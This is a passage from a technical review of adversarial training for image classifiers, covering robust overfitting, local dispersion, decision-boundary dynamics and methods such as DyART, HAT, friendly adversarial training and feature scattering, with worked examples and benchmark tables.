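Tian and Mao also varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, during PGD training on CIFAR-10, comparing no decay with rates of 0.0005 and 0.001. Stronger decay reduced both the gap between training and test error under attack and the new network's error on the induced distribution.

In these runs, the two quantities change together when the training method changes, which is stronger evidence that they are related than a single run in which both happen to rise. The runs do not show whether either quantity affects the other, since weight decay could act on each separately.

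The learning rate, which sets the size of weight updates, may also be a common cause. Tian and Mao largely followed the settings of Rice and colleagues, whose schedule lowers the learning rate at epoch 100, in the middle of the jump from 3.6% to 23.89%. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* attributes robust overfitting to this drop. With smaller updates, the network can fit more complex boundaries in small regions around the training images. After the drop, it correctly classified most of the adversarial examples that had fooled it before, but this improvement did not carry over to test images.

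### Local dispersion

To explain why the later distributions are harder to generalise from, Tian and Mao measured how much the result of an attack depends on its starting point. They add two independent random noises, ρ and ρ′, to the same image and run PGD from both starting points, keeping the results within ε of the image. The local dispersion is the average squared distance between the two results:

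γ_t(x, y) = average of ‖Q_t(x + ρ, y) − Q_t(x + ρ′, y)‖².

For example, suppose an image has two pixels and PGD can change each by at most 1. Against a linear classifier, PGD with enough steps always ends at the same corner of the allowed square, so the dispersion is zero. If the boundary is curved, half of the starting points might lead to one corner and half to another, so two random starts would end at different corners half the time.

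| Where the attack ends | Length of the perturbation | Local dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Always (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 |
| (1, 1) or (1, −1), equally often | 1.41 | ½ × 2² = 2 |
| (0.6, 0.6) or (0.6, −0.6), equally often | 0.85 | ½ × 1.2² = 0.72 |

The last row shows that perturbations can be shorter than those against the linear classifier and still be more dispersed.

Intuitively, a network generalises well if test images resemble training images. Suppose a training image and a test image are slightly different versions of the same picture. If dispersion is low, the attack moves them to nearly the same place, so what the network learned from the training image applies to the test image. If dispersion is high, the attack can separate them.

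Tian and Mao measured dispersion on test images with 250 pairs of noises per image. During PGD training, dispersion rose on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet and fell on MNIST, following the new network's error in each case. Tian later found the same upward trend on CIFAR-10 with three noise levels.

### The generalisation bound

Tian and Mao support the intuition with a theorem about the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on m training examples and its expected loss on the whole induced distribution. They assume that each natural image is a noisy version of a hidden image, and that the noise does not change the label. The loss never exceeds B and changes by at most β per unit of distance in input space. With probability at least 1 − τ,

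gap ≤ (2/√m) · [ β√γ̄ + β√d·ε + B(1 + √(½ log(1/τ))) ],

where γ̄ is the average local dispersion and d is the number of input values. Lower dispersion gives a smaller bound, whereas a theorem behind latent-distribution training favours diverse perturbations.

The theorem only weakly supports the explanation. It applies to a model chosen before seeing the training data, and for such a model, a standard inequality shows that the last term alone bounds the gap, so the dispersion term adds nothing. A guarantee for a network trained on the data must cover every model the training could have produced. Tian's thesis gives a version of such a guarantee, but the bound has no term for how flexible the models are, and one step of the proof replaces the average of a maximum with the maximum of an average, which can be smaller.

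Even if the bound were sound, it could not explain the size of the effect. Each pixel stays within ε of its original value, so √γ̄ can be at most 1.41 times √d·ε. With β and B fixed, going from no dispersion to the maximum would raise the bound by a factor of at most 2.4, but the new network's error on CIFAR-10 rose more than sixfold. The evidence for the dispersion explanation is the correlation found in the measurements.

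*Ignition Phase* (2025) derives a bound that uses a different quantity, the total distance the induced distribution moves between successive rounds of training. It proposes starting with standard training, which should make the later shifts smaller. This explanation is separate from dispersion, because the distance a distribution moves does not determine whether it becomes harder to learn.

### Shorter perturbations in more directions

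Tian and Mao also found that the average distance between an image and its perturbed versions fell during PGD training on all four data sets, while the angles between perturbations of the same image grew. The larger angles mean that the attack moved images in more varied directions late in training.

The printed formula for the angle uses the perturbed images instead of the changes made to them, so it may understate the spread. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the other two measurements still lead to the same conclusion, because perturbations that get shorter while the squared distance between them grows must point in less similar directions.

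Tian and Mao conjecture that this happens because the decision boundary becomes more irregular during training. Early on, the boundary is smooth, so attacks from nearby starting points move in similar directions, as they do for a linear classifier. Later, the network bends the boundary to fit the perturbed training images, and small changes in the starting point can send the attack toward different parts of it.

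They did not measure the boundary's shape, and other changes could have the same effect. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. Where the loss is nearly flat, small differences in the starting point can flip many of these signs and send the attack in a different direction, whatever the shape of the boundary. The angles also widened on MNIST, where there was no robust overfitting, so a spread in directions does not by itself indicate robust overfitting.

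Tian and Mao also did not measure images' distance to the boundary before and after an attack, or compare the perturbation's direction with the shortest route to the boundary, so their experiments don't show how much closer the perturbations bring images to it. A shorter perturbation could bring an image closer to the boundary than a longer one if the boundary has moved.

### Changing the attack's sign step

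In the thesis, Tian tested the role of the perturbations more directly by changing how PGD computes them. A sign step is very sensitive to the network's weights because a small update can flip the sign of a near-zero gradient entry and reverse that pixel's step. Tian replaced sign(g) with tanh(κg), a smooth function that approaches the sign function as κ grows.

With κ = 100,000, training on CIFAR-10 showed the usual robust overfitting after the learning rate dropped, but with κ = 10 it did not. Training with the raw gradient also kept the gap between training and test error small. Accuracy on clean test images improved as κ decreased.

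This is an intervention, so it is better evidence of causation than the checkpoints. However, the change also weakens the attack. A gradient entry of 0.001 produces a full step with κ = 100,000 but only 1% of a full step with κ = 10. The models trained with smoother steps remained vulnerable to ordinary PGD, even on their training images. Since smaller perturbation budgets also reduce robust overfitting, the experiment cannot separate the effect of smoother perturbations from that of weaker ones. The thesis does not explain why the dispersion rises.

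### Hard examples near the boundary

A rival explanation attributes robust overfitting to particular training images. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the images with the highest adversarial loss are often hard to recognise and may be mislabelled. Training a network to assign them fully to one class could then amount to training on noise. Two architectures ranked the images similarly by loss, with a rank correlation of 0.78, so the difficulty lies mainly in the images. Robust overfitting did not occur with a small perturbation budget.

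Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, connect this explanation to the decision boundary. In their linear model, hard examples are those close to the boundary, and an attack increases their difficulty much more than that of easy examples. If the score gap equals the distance to the boundary and the attack reduces it by 1, the probability of the wrong class rises from 38% to 62% for a point 0.5 from the boundary, but only from 0.7% to 1.8% for a point 5 away. The nearer point therefore gains far more influence over the next weight update.

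They then tested whether hard CIFAR-10 images help or harm the trained network. They ranked images by how often networks misclassified them during training and removed 10,000 of the 50,000:

| Training images removed | Accuracy on clean test images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images improved robust accuracy despite leaving less training data. The gain shrank at smaller perturbation budgets, which suggests that the perturbations are part of the reason these images lower robust accuracy.

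Other tests indicate that the network memorises these images instead of learning something general from them. Robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest training images was as high as 100% when Lee and colleagues trained on all the data, but 0% when they left those images out. PGD training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave a robust accuracy of 8.68%, below the 10% expected from random guessing, although ordinary training on the same images gave 77.60% accuracy on clean test images. Replacing the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones hardly changed robust accuracy on test data.

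The pruning experiment is good evidence that training on some perturbed images does harm, but the gain was only 1.56 points, and accuracy on clean images fell by 2.49 points. The result fits Tian and Mao's account, since memorising hard images could cause the boundary's irregularity. If so, removing them should also lower dispersion, which repeating the experiment could test. Which examples matter is unsettled too. Tian and Mao note another account, in which images with small adversarial losses cause robust overfitting.

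### Features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proposes that networks lose useful features late in training. Some features are shared by several classes, as wheels are by cars and trucks. Wheels help the network distinguish a car from a bird, but they also raise the score for "truck". Learning shared features helps the network early in training. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features unique to cars, but it then has fewer other features to use when an attack disrupts those.

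To measure how much classes rely on the same features, Wei and colleagues multiplied each latent feature by its weight in a class's score and averaged the results over perturbed test images of that class. They then compared the resulting lists for every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities. With ten classes, the highest possible total is 90.

| Training budget | Best epoch: similarity | Best epoch: robust accuracy | Last epoch: similarity | Last epoch: robust accuracy |
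|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 47.8% | 9.0 | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 38.7% | 8.7 | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 31.3% | 8.4 | 28.1% |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, the similarity barely changed between the best and last epochs. The drop also appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, under ℓ2 attacks, and in a transformer.

The explanation also covers the benefit of soft labels, which give some probability to classes other than the true one. Training with them penalizes a network less for giving an image of a car some probability of being a truck. When Wei and colleagues trained with soft labels from another network, the similarity stayed about the same from the best epoch to the last, and there was less robust overfitting.

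They also prove that, in a three-class linear model, minimising the adversarial loss gives shared features no weight once the perturbation budget passes a threshold, even though some weight on them would raise robust accuracy. Because the loss in this proof averages over the whole data distribution, the result concerns a mismatch between loss and accuracy, not overfitting to a limited training set.

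Most of the evidence is again a correlation between two quantities that change in the same period. Soft labels are an intervention, but besides affecting shared features, they make the network less likely to memorise doubtful labels, so their success fits the hard-example explanation equally well.

### Overconfidence and lost margins

Zhang, Backes and Zhang suggest that the problem is overconfidence. Late in training, a network confidently assigns most perturbed training images to their true class, so the attack no longer produces examples that are hard to classify. They measure certainty by the variance of the class scores on perturbed images. Their method first adjusts the weights to reduce this variance, then generates the perturbations and trains on them. This improved robustness when combined with several forms of adversarial training, and it reduced robust overfitting. The result supports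 changing the induced distribution as a remedy, although this method makes the perturbed images less clearly members of their own class instead of keeping them away from the boundary.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) comes closest to observing the boundary during robust overfitting. It compares the network at its most robust epoch with the network at the end of training, and identifies test images that resisted attack at the earlier epoch but not at the end. The final network still classified the clean versions correctly, so for each image the attack had found a boundary crossing within the budget that it had not found before. The paper attributes this to the network fitting noise in the training data, which distorts the boundary and reduces the margins of some test images.

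## How the decision boundary moves in response

Tian and Mao froze the network at each checkpoint before measuring the distribution it induced. During training, however, the boundary keeps shifting. Ideally, it moves away from every training point that is too close, but it moves closer to a sizeable minority of points.

### The speed of the boundary

The margin R of a correctly classified point x is its distance to the nearest boundary point, x̂. Xu and colleagues treat training as continuous, so the weights θ change at a rate θ′. For gradient descent, θ′ is minus the gradient of the loss. They define the boundary's speed relative to x as the rate at which R changes, so a positive speed means the boundary is moving away from x.

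For ℓ2 distance, the derivation starts from the fact that x̂ stays on the boundary, so the score gap φ at x̂ stays at zero:

∇ₓφ(x̂)·x̂′ + ∇_θφ(x̂)·θ′ = 0.

The shortest line from x meets the boundary at a right angle, so ∇ₓφ(x̂) points from x̂ straight back to x. Only the part of x̂'s motion along this line changes the distance:

R′ = −∇ₓφ(x̂)·x̂′ / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖₂.

Combining the two equations gives

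speed = ∇_θφ(x̂)·θ′ / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖₂.

The numerator is the rate at which the update raises the score gap at the old boundary point, and the denominator converts that rise into a distance. If the update raises the gap at x̂ by 0.3 and the gap falls by 30 per unit of distance, the boundary moves back by 0.01. If the gap falls by only 4 per unit, the boundary moves back by 0.075. For ℓ∞ margins, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient replaces the ℓ2 norm.

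The formula assumes that x̂ moves smoothly. In practice, a different stretch of the boundary can suddenly become the nearest one, and the formula then describes the old stretch rather than the margin.

### Two examples pulling on one line

In a linear model, an update can increase one point's margin while reducing another's. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) and the constant b is fixed at zero. The boundary is then the vertical line through the origin, and an update can only rotate it about the origin. Two positive examples, A at (0.5, 2) and B at (0.5, −1), both have a margin of 0.5.

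An ℓ2 perturbation with ε = 0.5 moves them onto the boundary, to (0, 2) and (0, −1), where the model gives each class a probability of one half. Gradient descent on their average logistic loss then changes the weights at the rate

½ · [½ · (0, 2) + ½ · (0, −1)] = (0, 0.25).

The speed formula gives a boundary speed of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 away from A and 0.25 toward B. After a step of size 0.1, A's margin is 0.55 and B's is 0.475.

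B's own perturbed example pushes the boundary away from B at 0.25, but A's example pulls it closer at 0.5. With two classes, this holds for networks too. If the perturbed point coincides with x̂, that example's contribution to its own speed is

(q/n) · ‖∇_θφ(x̂)‖₂² / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖₂,

where q is the probability of the wrong class at x̂ and n is the number of examples in the batch. This is never negative, so any loss of margin must come from the other examples in the batch. If PGD ends somewhere other than x̂, the guarantee no longer holds.

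### One update on CIFAR-10

Xu and colleagues measured these speeds on CIFAR-10, starting from two partly trained versions of ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network. The version with ordinary training had 85% accuracy on clean images but no robust accuracy. The version with adversarial training had 75% accuracy on clean images and 42% under 20-step PGD.

Researchers applied one adversarial training update to each of two networks, using ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For every correctly classified image in the batch, they searched for the nearest boundary point and computed the boundary's speed there. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the images with margins below 8/255 in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the update used those images.

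An update in a random direction would bring the boundary closer to about half of the points, so adversarial training does much better than chance. The experiment covers only one batch at one moment in training. A point that loses margin in one update may regain it in the next, and the speeds do not measure how often the loss lasts.

### Raising small margins directly

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), puts the margins themselves into the loss. It minimises the ordinary loss on clean images plus a weighted average of

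h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The loss decreases as a point's margin grows, most steeply when the margin is small, so an update reduces the loss most by moving the boundary away from the points with the smallest margins. Increasing a margin beyond r₀ doesn't reduce the loss further.

This preference for small margins is mild with the published CIFAR-10 settings, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255. The push on a point at the cutoff is still 83% as strong as at the boundary, before allowing for differences in steepness. The selection of points therefore depends more on the cutoff than on the exponential. For Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the settings were α = 5 and r₀ = 32/255, which give 53%.

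Finding the nearest boundary point exactly would require a separate calculation for every rival class. DyART instead replaces the highest rival score with a smooth approximation,

(1/β) · log Σ exp(β s_j), summed over the wrong classes j.

The resulting soft boundary is never farther from the point than the real one. With ten classes and β = 5, the true score gap on the soft boundary is at most log(9)/5, or about 0.44.

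In a repeat of the single-update test on the ordinarily trained network, 15.3% of points with margins below 4/255 had shrinking margins under DyART, down from 29.2%. The improvement in the final models was smaller. The table compares wide residual networks under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. GAIRAT and MAIL are versions of adversarial training that give more weight to examples near the boundary. GAIRAT measures nearness by the number of PGD steps needed to change the prediction, and MAIL measures it by the score gap.

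| Method | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA Training | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 7.55% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96% | 69.11% | 50.14% | 16.98% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

DyART matches standard adversarial training on clean images and is 1.5 points more robust at 8/255, but TRADES remains ahead at 16/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, DyART beats standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART on clean images and at every perturbation size. GAIRAT's low scores show that weighting examples by nearness to the boundary can make results much worse, at least when nearness is measured crudely.

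### Margins in perpendicular directions

The speed formula describes the boundary only at the nearest point. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured margins separately in many directions. They found that shifting training points in one direction can reshape the boundary in perpendicular directions.

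The clearest case uses artificial data with 100 dimensions. The two classes lie at +*a* and −*a* in one direction and alternate in stripes ten units apart in a second direction. The other 98 dimensions contain only noise. When *a* was below 0.2, a network separated the classes by the stripes and was almost insensitive to the first direction. When *a* rose above 0.5, the network abruptly switched to a straight boundary based on the first direction alone. It classified all test points correctly in both cases. Moving the training points by a few tenths of a unit in the first direction therefore removed the boundaries between the stripes in the perpendicular direction.

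Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave a similar pattern. The perturbations were almost entirely low-frequency changes, which vary slowly across the image, but the margins grew most in high-frequency directions, which correspond to fine pixel detail. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that small shifts can prevent the network from detecting some features, so that its boundary no longer depends on them. In a supporting test, they filtered the high frequencies out of the training images and continued training an ordinary network for a few epochs, which made it insensitive to high frequencies. But the filter removed those features directly, whereas adversarial perturbations barely change them, so the link between the two cases rests on the analogy with the artificial data.

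The effect of a perturbed example can also be local. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 with 90% accuracy was trained a little further after 100 of its CIFAR-10 training images were replaced with versions moved just across the boundary, with their original labels kept. Around those 100 images, the boundary moved a long way in the direction of the original perturbation. It changed much less around 1,000 unmodified training images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

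### Excess margin and helper examples

Adversarial training can also move the boundary too far. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that it enlarges the margin more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, and they attribute part of the loss in clean accuracy to this. The larger margin reduces accuracy only where it includes clean images of another class.

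Their remedy, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), adds training examples that limit how far the boundary moves. For an image x with perturbation δ, the helper example is x + 2δ. According to *HALO* (2025), the helper's label is the class that an ordinarily trained model predicts at x + δ, which is often wrong for x. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes HAT as a variant of TRADES with an extra loss term for the helpers.

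Suppose a positive example lies at 1.0 on a line, the budget is 0.3, and an ordinary model has its boundary at 0.8. The perturbed example at 0.7 keeps its positive label, but the ordinary model classifies it as negative, so the helper at 0.4 gets a negative label. The new boundary must fall between 0.4 and 0.7 to fit both, for a margin of 0.3 to 0.6. Without the helper, the boundary could move as far as the perturbed negative examples.

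At a budget of 8/255, a full-size perturbation puts the helper 16/255 from the image. DyART, which pushes the boundary out, stops enlarging margins at the same distance on CIFAR-10, so its target is similar to that of the helper method, which pulls the boundary back.

*Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists AutoAttack results for HAT on CIFAR-10. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, report TRADES on networks of similar size:

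| Network | Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | HAT | 84.90% | 49.08% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | HAT | 86.12% | 51.75% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 85.35% | 51.88% |

HAT has a clear advantage on the small network and almost none on the large ones. The two sets of results come from different training runs and settings, so the helpers may not account for the whole difference.

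### Stopping soon after misclassification

HAT keeps the perturbed training examples and adds others, whereas Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) change the perturbed examples themselves in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. They argue that PGD pushes many points far across the boundary into regions occupied by the other class, an effect they call cross-over mixture. The model then has to fit nearby points with conflicting labels.

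Their friendly adversarial training looks for a perturbed point that the model misclassifies by a small amount and has the lowest loss among such points. In practice, it runs PGD until the model makes a mistake, takes τ more steps, and stops. In the line example used earlier for uncertainty-driven perturbations (start at 0.30, boundary at 0, budget 0.50, steps of 0.04), the final positions are:

| Method | Final position |
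|---|---|
| Friendly, τ = 0 | −0.02 |
| Friendly, τ = 1 | −0.06 |
| Full PGD | −0.20 |

An example at 0.60 ends at 0.10 in all three cases, because the attack uses its full budget without causing a mistake. The method therefore perturbs vulnerable points less and applies the full budget to points that remain correctly classified. As the model becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps to cause a mistake, so the perturbations grow stronger without any schedule.

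To look for mixing between classes, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on clean images from two CIFAR-10 classes and then on perturbed ones, and plotted a late layer's activations in two dimensions. Full PGD mixed the classes heavily, while PGD with τ = 0 kept them mostly apart. They note that mixing may not be visible in pixel space. A two-dimensional plot can also exaggerate mixing, since classes that overlap in it may be separate in the layer's other dimensions.

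Training at different budgets gives stronger evidence because the architecture and data stay the same and only the stopping rule changes. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training fell sharply once the training budget exceeded 0.06, or about 15/255. Friendly training with τ = 0 or 1 stayed robust at larger budgets, but with τ = 3 it began to fail above 0.09. Pushing points far past the boundary appears to do harm at these budgets. However, when the training budget exceeded about 0.075, both methods did poorly under the C&W attack, which uses a different loss from PGD, so some of the apparent robustness may be specific to PGD.

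At the usual budget, the benefit is mainly in clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report these results for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Training budget | Clean | 20-step PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| Friendly TRADES | 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% |
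| Friendly TRADES | 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% |

With τ = 0, the models had higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than with τ = 1. Beyond τ = 2, clean accuracy kept falling while robust accuracy levelled off. A small overshoot past the boundary therefore improves robustness, but a larger one mostly reduces clean accuracy.

### Perturbation strength near the boundary

Wang and colleagues asked which images need strong perturbations. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and defined boundary samples as images that the model classifies correctly but that an attack can make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget (0.8/255). They then reduced the perturbations of these images to that tenth, or to zero, and kept those of the other images at full strength.

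When the researchers weakened the perturbations of boundary samples, robust accuracy barely changed, and a small perturbation gave better clean accuracy. Robust accuracy dropped substantially when they weakened the perturbations of the other images instead. They infer that strong perturbations of boundary samples complicate the boundary without teaching the model anything that carries over to new images.

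The experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation. If few images can be fooled with a tenth of the budget, changing their perturbations would have little effect whatever their position. A fairer control would be to weaken the perturbations of an equal number of other images, chosen at random. Still, the result agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that removing the hardest training images improved robust accuracy.

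Robust Alignment Adversarial Training keeps boundary samples at a tenth of the budget and adds a consistency penalty. To compute the penalty, the method attacks two randomly altered copies of an image, such as different crops. The penalty pushes the model's prediction for a blend of the attacked copies to match the blend of its predictions for the unattacked ones. Compared with standard adversarial training, the method raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. On a wide network, the gains were 0.05 and 0.80 points.

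### Hard examples and small changes in score

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, disputes the usual view that models fail on hard examples because they have not learned them well enough. Wang and Liu measured how much an attack changes the class scores of CIFAR-10 test images. Successful attacks changed the scores more than failed ones in an ordinarily trained network, but less in an adversarially trained one.

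Adversarial training rewards a model for giving similar outputs before and after a perturbation. By that standard, the model has already learned the examples it fails on better than the ones it gets right. Wang and Liu conclude that it learns hard examples too thoroughly. It ignores perturbations to these examples as noise, so the boundary ends up too close to them.

The measurement supports the last part of this account better than the rest. Suppose an attack lowers one image's score gap from 6 to 2 and another's from 1 to −1. The second attack succeeds with half the change because the image started closer to the boundary in score. If hard images start with small gaps, whatever the cause, we would expect small changes among the failures. The model was also not trained on the test images, so their scores do not directly show how thoroughly it learned its hard training examples. Lee and colleagues'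 memorisation tests provide more direct evidence of that.

Wang and Liu's remedy is a penalty that makes the scores change evenly along the path from the clean image to the perturbed one. By default, it compares the change over the first half of the path with the change over the second half. The two are always equal in a linear model, so the penalty favours networks that are closer to linear around each image. Being closer to linear does not by itself determine where the boundary goes.

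Adding the penalty to standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 48.00%. Adding it to TRADES raised clean accuracy by 0.35 points but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.15 points. The penalty has a real effect for some methods, but the effect is too small to show whether over-learning is the main problem.

### The case for training at the boundary

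With two classes, an example's loss gradient with respect to the weights is proportional to q, the probability the model gives to the wrong class. A point with a score gap of 6 has a q of 0.25%, while a point on the boundary has a q of 50%. If the scores are equally sensitive to the weights at both points, the gradient is about 200 times as large at the boundary. A clean image that the model classifies confidently therefore does little to move the boundary, even if a misclassified point lies well within the perturbation budget. Perturbing the image toward the boundary exposes that error and produces a larger gradient for correcting it.

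The experiments mostly support this. Training on 100 images that had been moved across the boundary made the boundary shift away from them, and Wang and colleagues' network lost much of its robustness when they weakened the perturbations of most images. Friendly training still moves vulnerable points across the boundary, and DyART computes its margin updates at points on the soft boundary. The evidence against standard PGD concerns the distance it pushes points past the boundary and the conflicts between the resulting updates, more than the direction of the push.

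How a method combines its training examples can matter more than where it places them relative to the boundary. MMA Training and DyART both train on the nearest boundary points, but MMA Training reached 44.02% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 54.69% for DyART. Xu and colleagues point out that MMA Training averages the cross-entropy loss evenly over these points, which increases margins only indirectly and does not prioritize the smallest ones.

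## Feature scattering: perturbing a batch without labels

Friendly training limits how far a label-driven perturbation can push an image past the boundary, whereas Zhang and Wang's method, feature scattering, perturbs images without using their labels. It perturbs a whole batch at once to make the network's outputs for the perturbed batch differ as much as possible from its outputs for the clean one. The network then trains on the perturbed images with their original labels. In 2019 the method seemed far more robust than PGD training, but a year later it proved less robust under stronger attacks.

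### The argument against label-driven perturbations

Zhang and Wang start from the premise that clean images barely constrain the boundary away from the data manifold. The direction of a label-driven perturbation depends on the current model's boundary there. In the linear example, the perturbation either rotated or shortened the line joining the two classes, depending on the angle of the boundary.

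They also object that adversarial directions overlap heavily between images, so label-driven perturbations should crowd many images into the same region. Their other objection is that PGD computes each perturbation separately, which ignores how the images in a batch lie relative to one another. They therefore propose disturbing this arrangement instead of aiming each image at the boundary.

Zhang and Wang don't measure the crowding or the tilting on real images. Apart from earlier research and their toy figure, their evidence for the method is the robustness of the trained models.

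### Optimal transport between two batches

The method needs a distance between two sets of images. For one clean image x_i and one perturbed image x′_j, Zhang and Wang use the cosine cost

c(x_i, x′_j) = 1 − cos(f(x_i), f(x′_j)),

where f(x) is the network's feature vector for x. The cost is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite.

To compare whole batches, they use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move weight from one set of points to another. Give each of the n clean images a weight of 1/n, and let each perturbed image receive 1/n. A transport plan T lists how much weight moves from each clean image to each perturbed one, so each of its rows and columns adds up to 1/n. The distance between the batches is the cost of the cheapest plan:

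D = min Σ T_ij · c(x_i, x′_j), over all plans T.

Suppose a batch has two images with these costs:

| | Perturbed image 1 | Perturbed image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Clean image 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Matching each clean image to its own perturbed version gives ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.30. Swapping the partners gives a lower total, ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.20, so the swap is optimal and D = 0.20.

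Only the pairs in the lowest-cost plan affect the gradient. To raise D, perturbed image 1 has to move away from clean image 2, and perturbed image 2 from clean image 1. The costs of 0.2 and 0.4 between each image and its own perturbed version have no effect at first. If the perturbations raised both swapped costs by more than 0.1 and left the other costs unchanged, matching each image to its own perturbed version would have the lower total cost, and those pairs would determine the gradient instead.

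The Sinkhorn algorithm approximates the plan with the lowest total cost. It converts each cost into exp(−c/λ), then rescales the rows and columns in turn until they all have the right sums. A smaller λ puts more of the weight on low-cost pairs. With λ = 0.1, the example's plan puts 73% of the weight on the swapped pairs and 27% on the others. Zhang and Wang set λ to 0.01, which in the example puts more than 99.99% on the swapped pairs.

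### One ascent step, then ordinary training

For each batch, the training procedure has four steps:

1. Add random noise of up to ε to every pixel.
2. Compute the costs between all clean and perturbed images, and solve for the transport plan.
3. Move every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises D, then return it to the allowed range.
4. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels in softened form.

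The single step is large enough that a pixel ends at the edge of the budget if its noise already points in the direction of the step. If the noise points the other way, the step carries the pixel back past its original value. The average change is three quarters of the budget, or 6/255 when ε is 8/255.

A conference reviewer of Zhang and Wang's paper read step 3 as holding the transport plan fixed while computing the gradient. With exact transport, this gives the correct gradient wherever the optimal plan is unique, because a tiny change in the transport costs leaves that plan optimal.

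Feature scattering no longer follows the minimax objective. In PGD training, the perturbation raises the same loss that the weight update lowers, so a low training loss means the attack failed to find errors. In feature scattering, the perturbation raises D instead, so a low loss shows only that the network classifies the scattered images correctly. Other perturbations within the budget may have a much higher loss.

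Zhang and Wang describe the result as ordinary training plus a penalty that depends jointly on all the images in the batch. The submitted version of their paper stated this as a theorem. The reviewers agreed that the theorem was meaningless because it never defined "coupled", and any uncoupled penalty becomes coupled if one adds an arbitrarily small joint term. The published version makes the same point without a theorem.

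### Features that are class scores

The method's features are the class scores, so moving them far enough takes an example across the decision boundary and changes its predicted class. If the features were an early layer's activations, a perturbation could change them considerably without changing the class. Zhang and Wang define f as the network up to the softmax layer, which converts class scores into probabilities. In their released code, *attack_methods.py*, the network returns both class scores and a separate feature vector, but the code computes the transport cost from the scores and doesn't use the feature vector.

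A batch of one cat and one dog shows how this works. Suppose the clean scores for (cat, dog) are (4, 0) and (0, 4). The table compares matching each image only to itself with optimal transport:

| Effect of the perturbation | Perturbed scores | Cost, each image matched to itself | Cost, optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| Both images reach the boundary | (4, 4) and (4, 4) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
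| The cat becomes a second dog | (0, 4) and (0, 4) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The images trade classes | (0, 4) and (4, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |

When each image is matched to itself, the objective is highest if both images cross the boundary. With optimal transport, swapping the two adds nothing to the objective, because the perturbed dog's scores match the clean cat's. The objective is still higher when one image crosses than when both stop at the boundary. Optimal transport therefore discourages crossings in which classes exchange places, but not crossing in general.

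The cosine cost also measures movement toward the decision boundary only loosely. Shrinking the scores from (4, 0) to (2, 0) halves the score gap, but the cosine cost is zero. With a third class, moving from (4, 0, 0) to (4, −4, 0) has a cosine cost of 0.29, the same as moving to (4, 4, 0), although only the second change reaches the boundary.

The random start further weakens the connection between the perturbation and the decision boundary. As with TRADES, the gradient at the clean image is zero, so the random noise determines the step's direction, which may be away from the boundary.

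Feature scattering is therefore aimed less directly at the boundary than PGD is, but nothing in the method stops images from approaching it. The toy figure doesn't show how often this happens with photographs, so that has to be tested experimentally. Label leaking can still occur without the use of labels, because the class scores that shape the perturbation usually predict the label.

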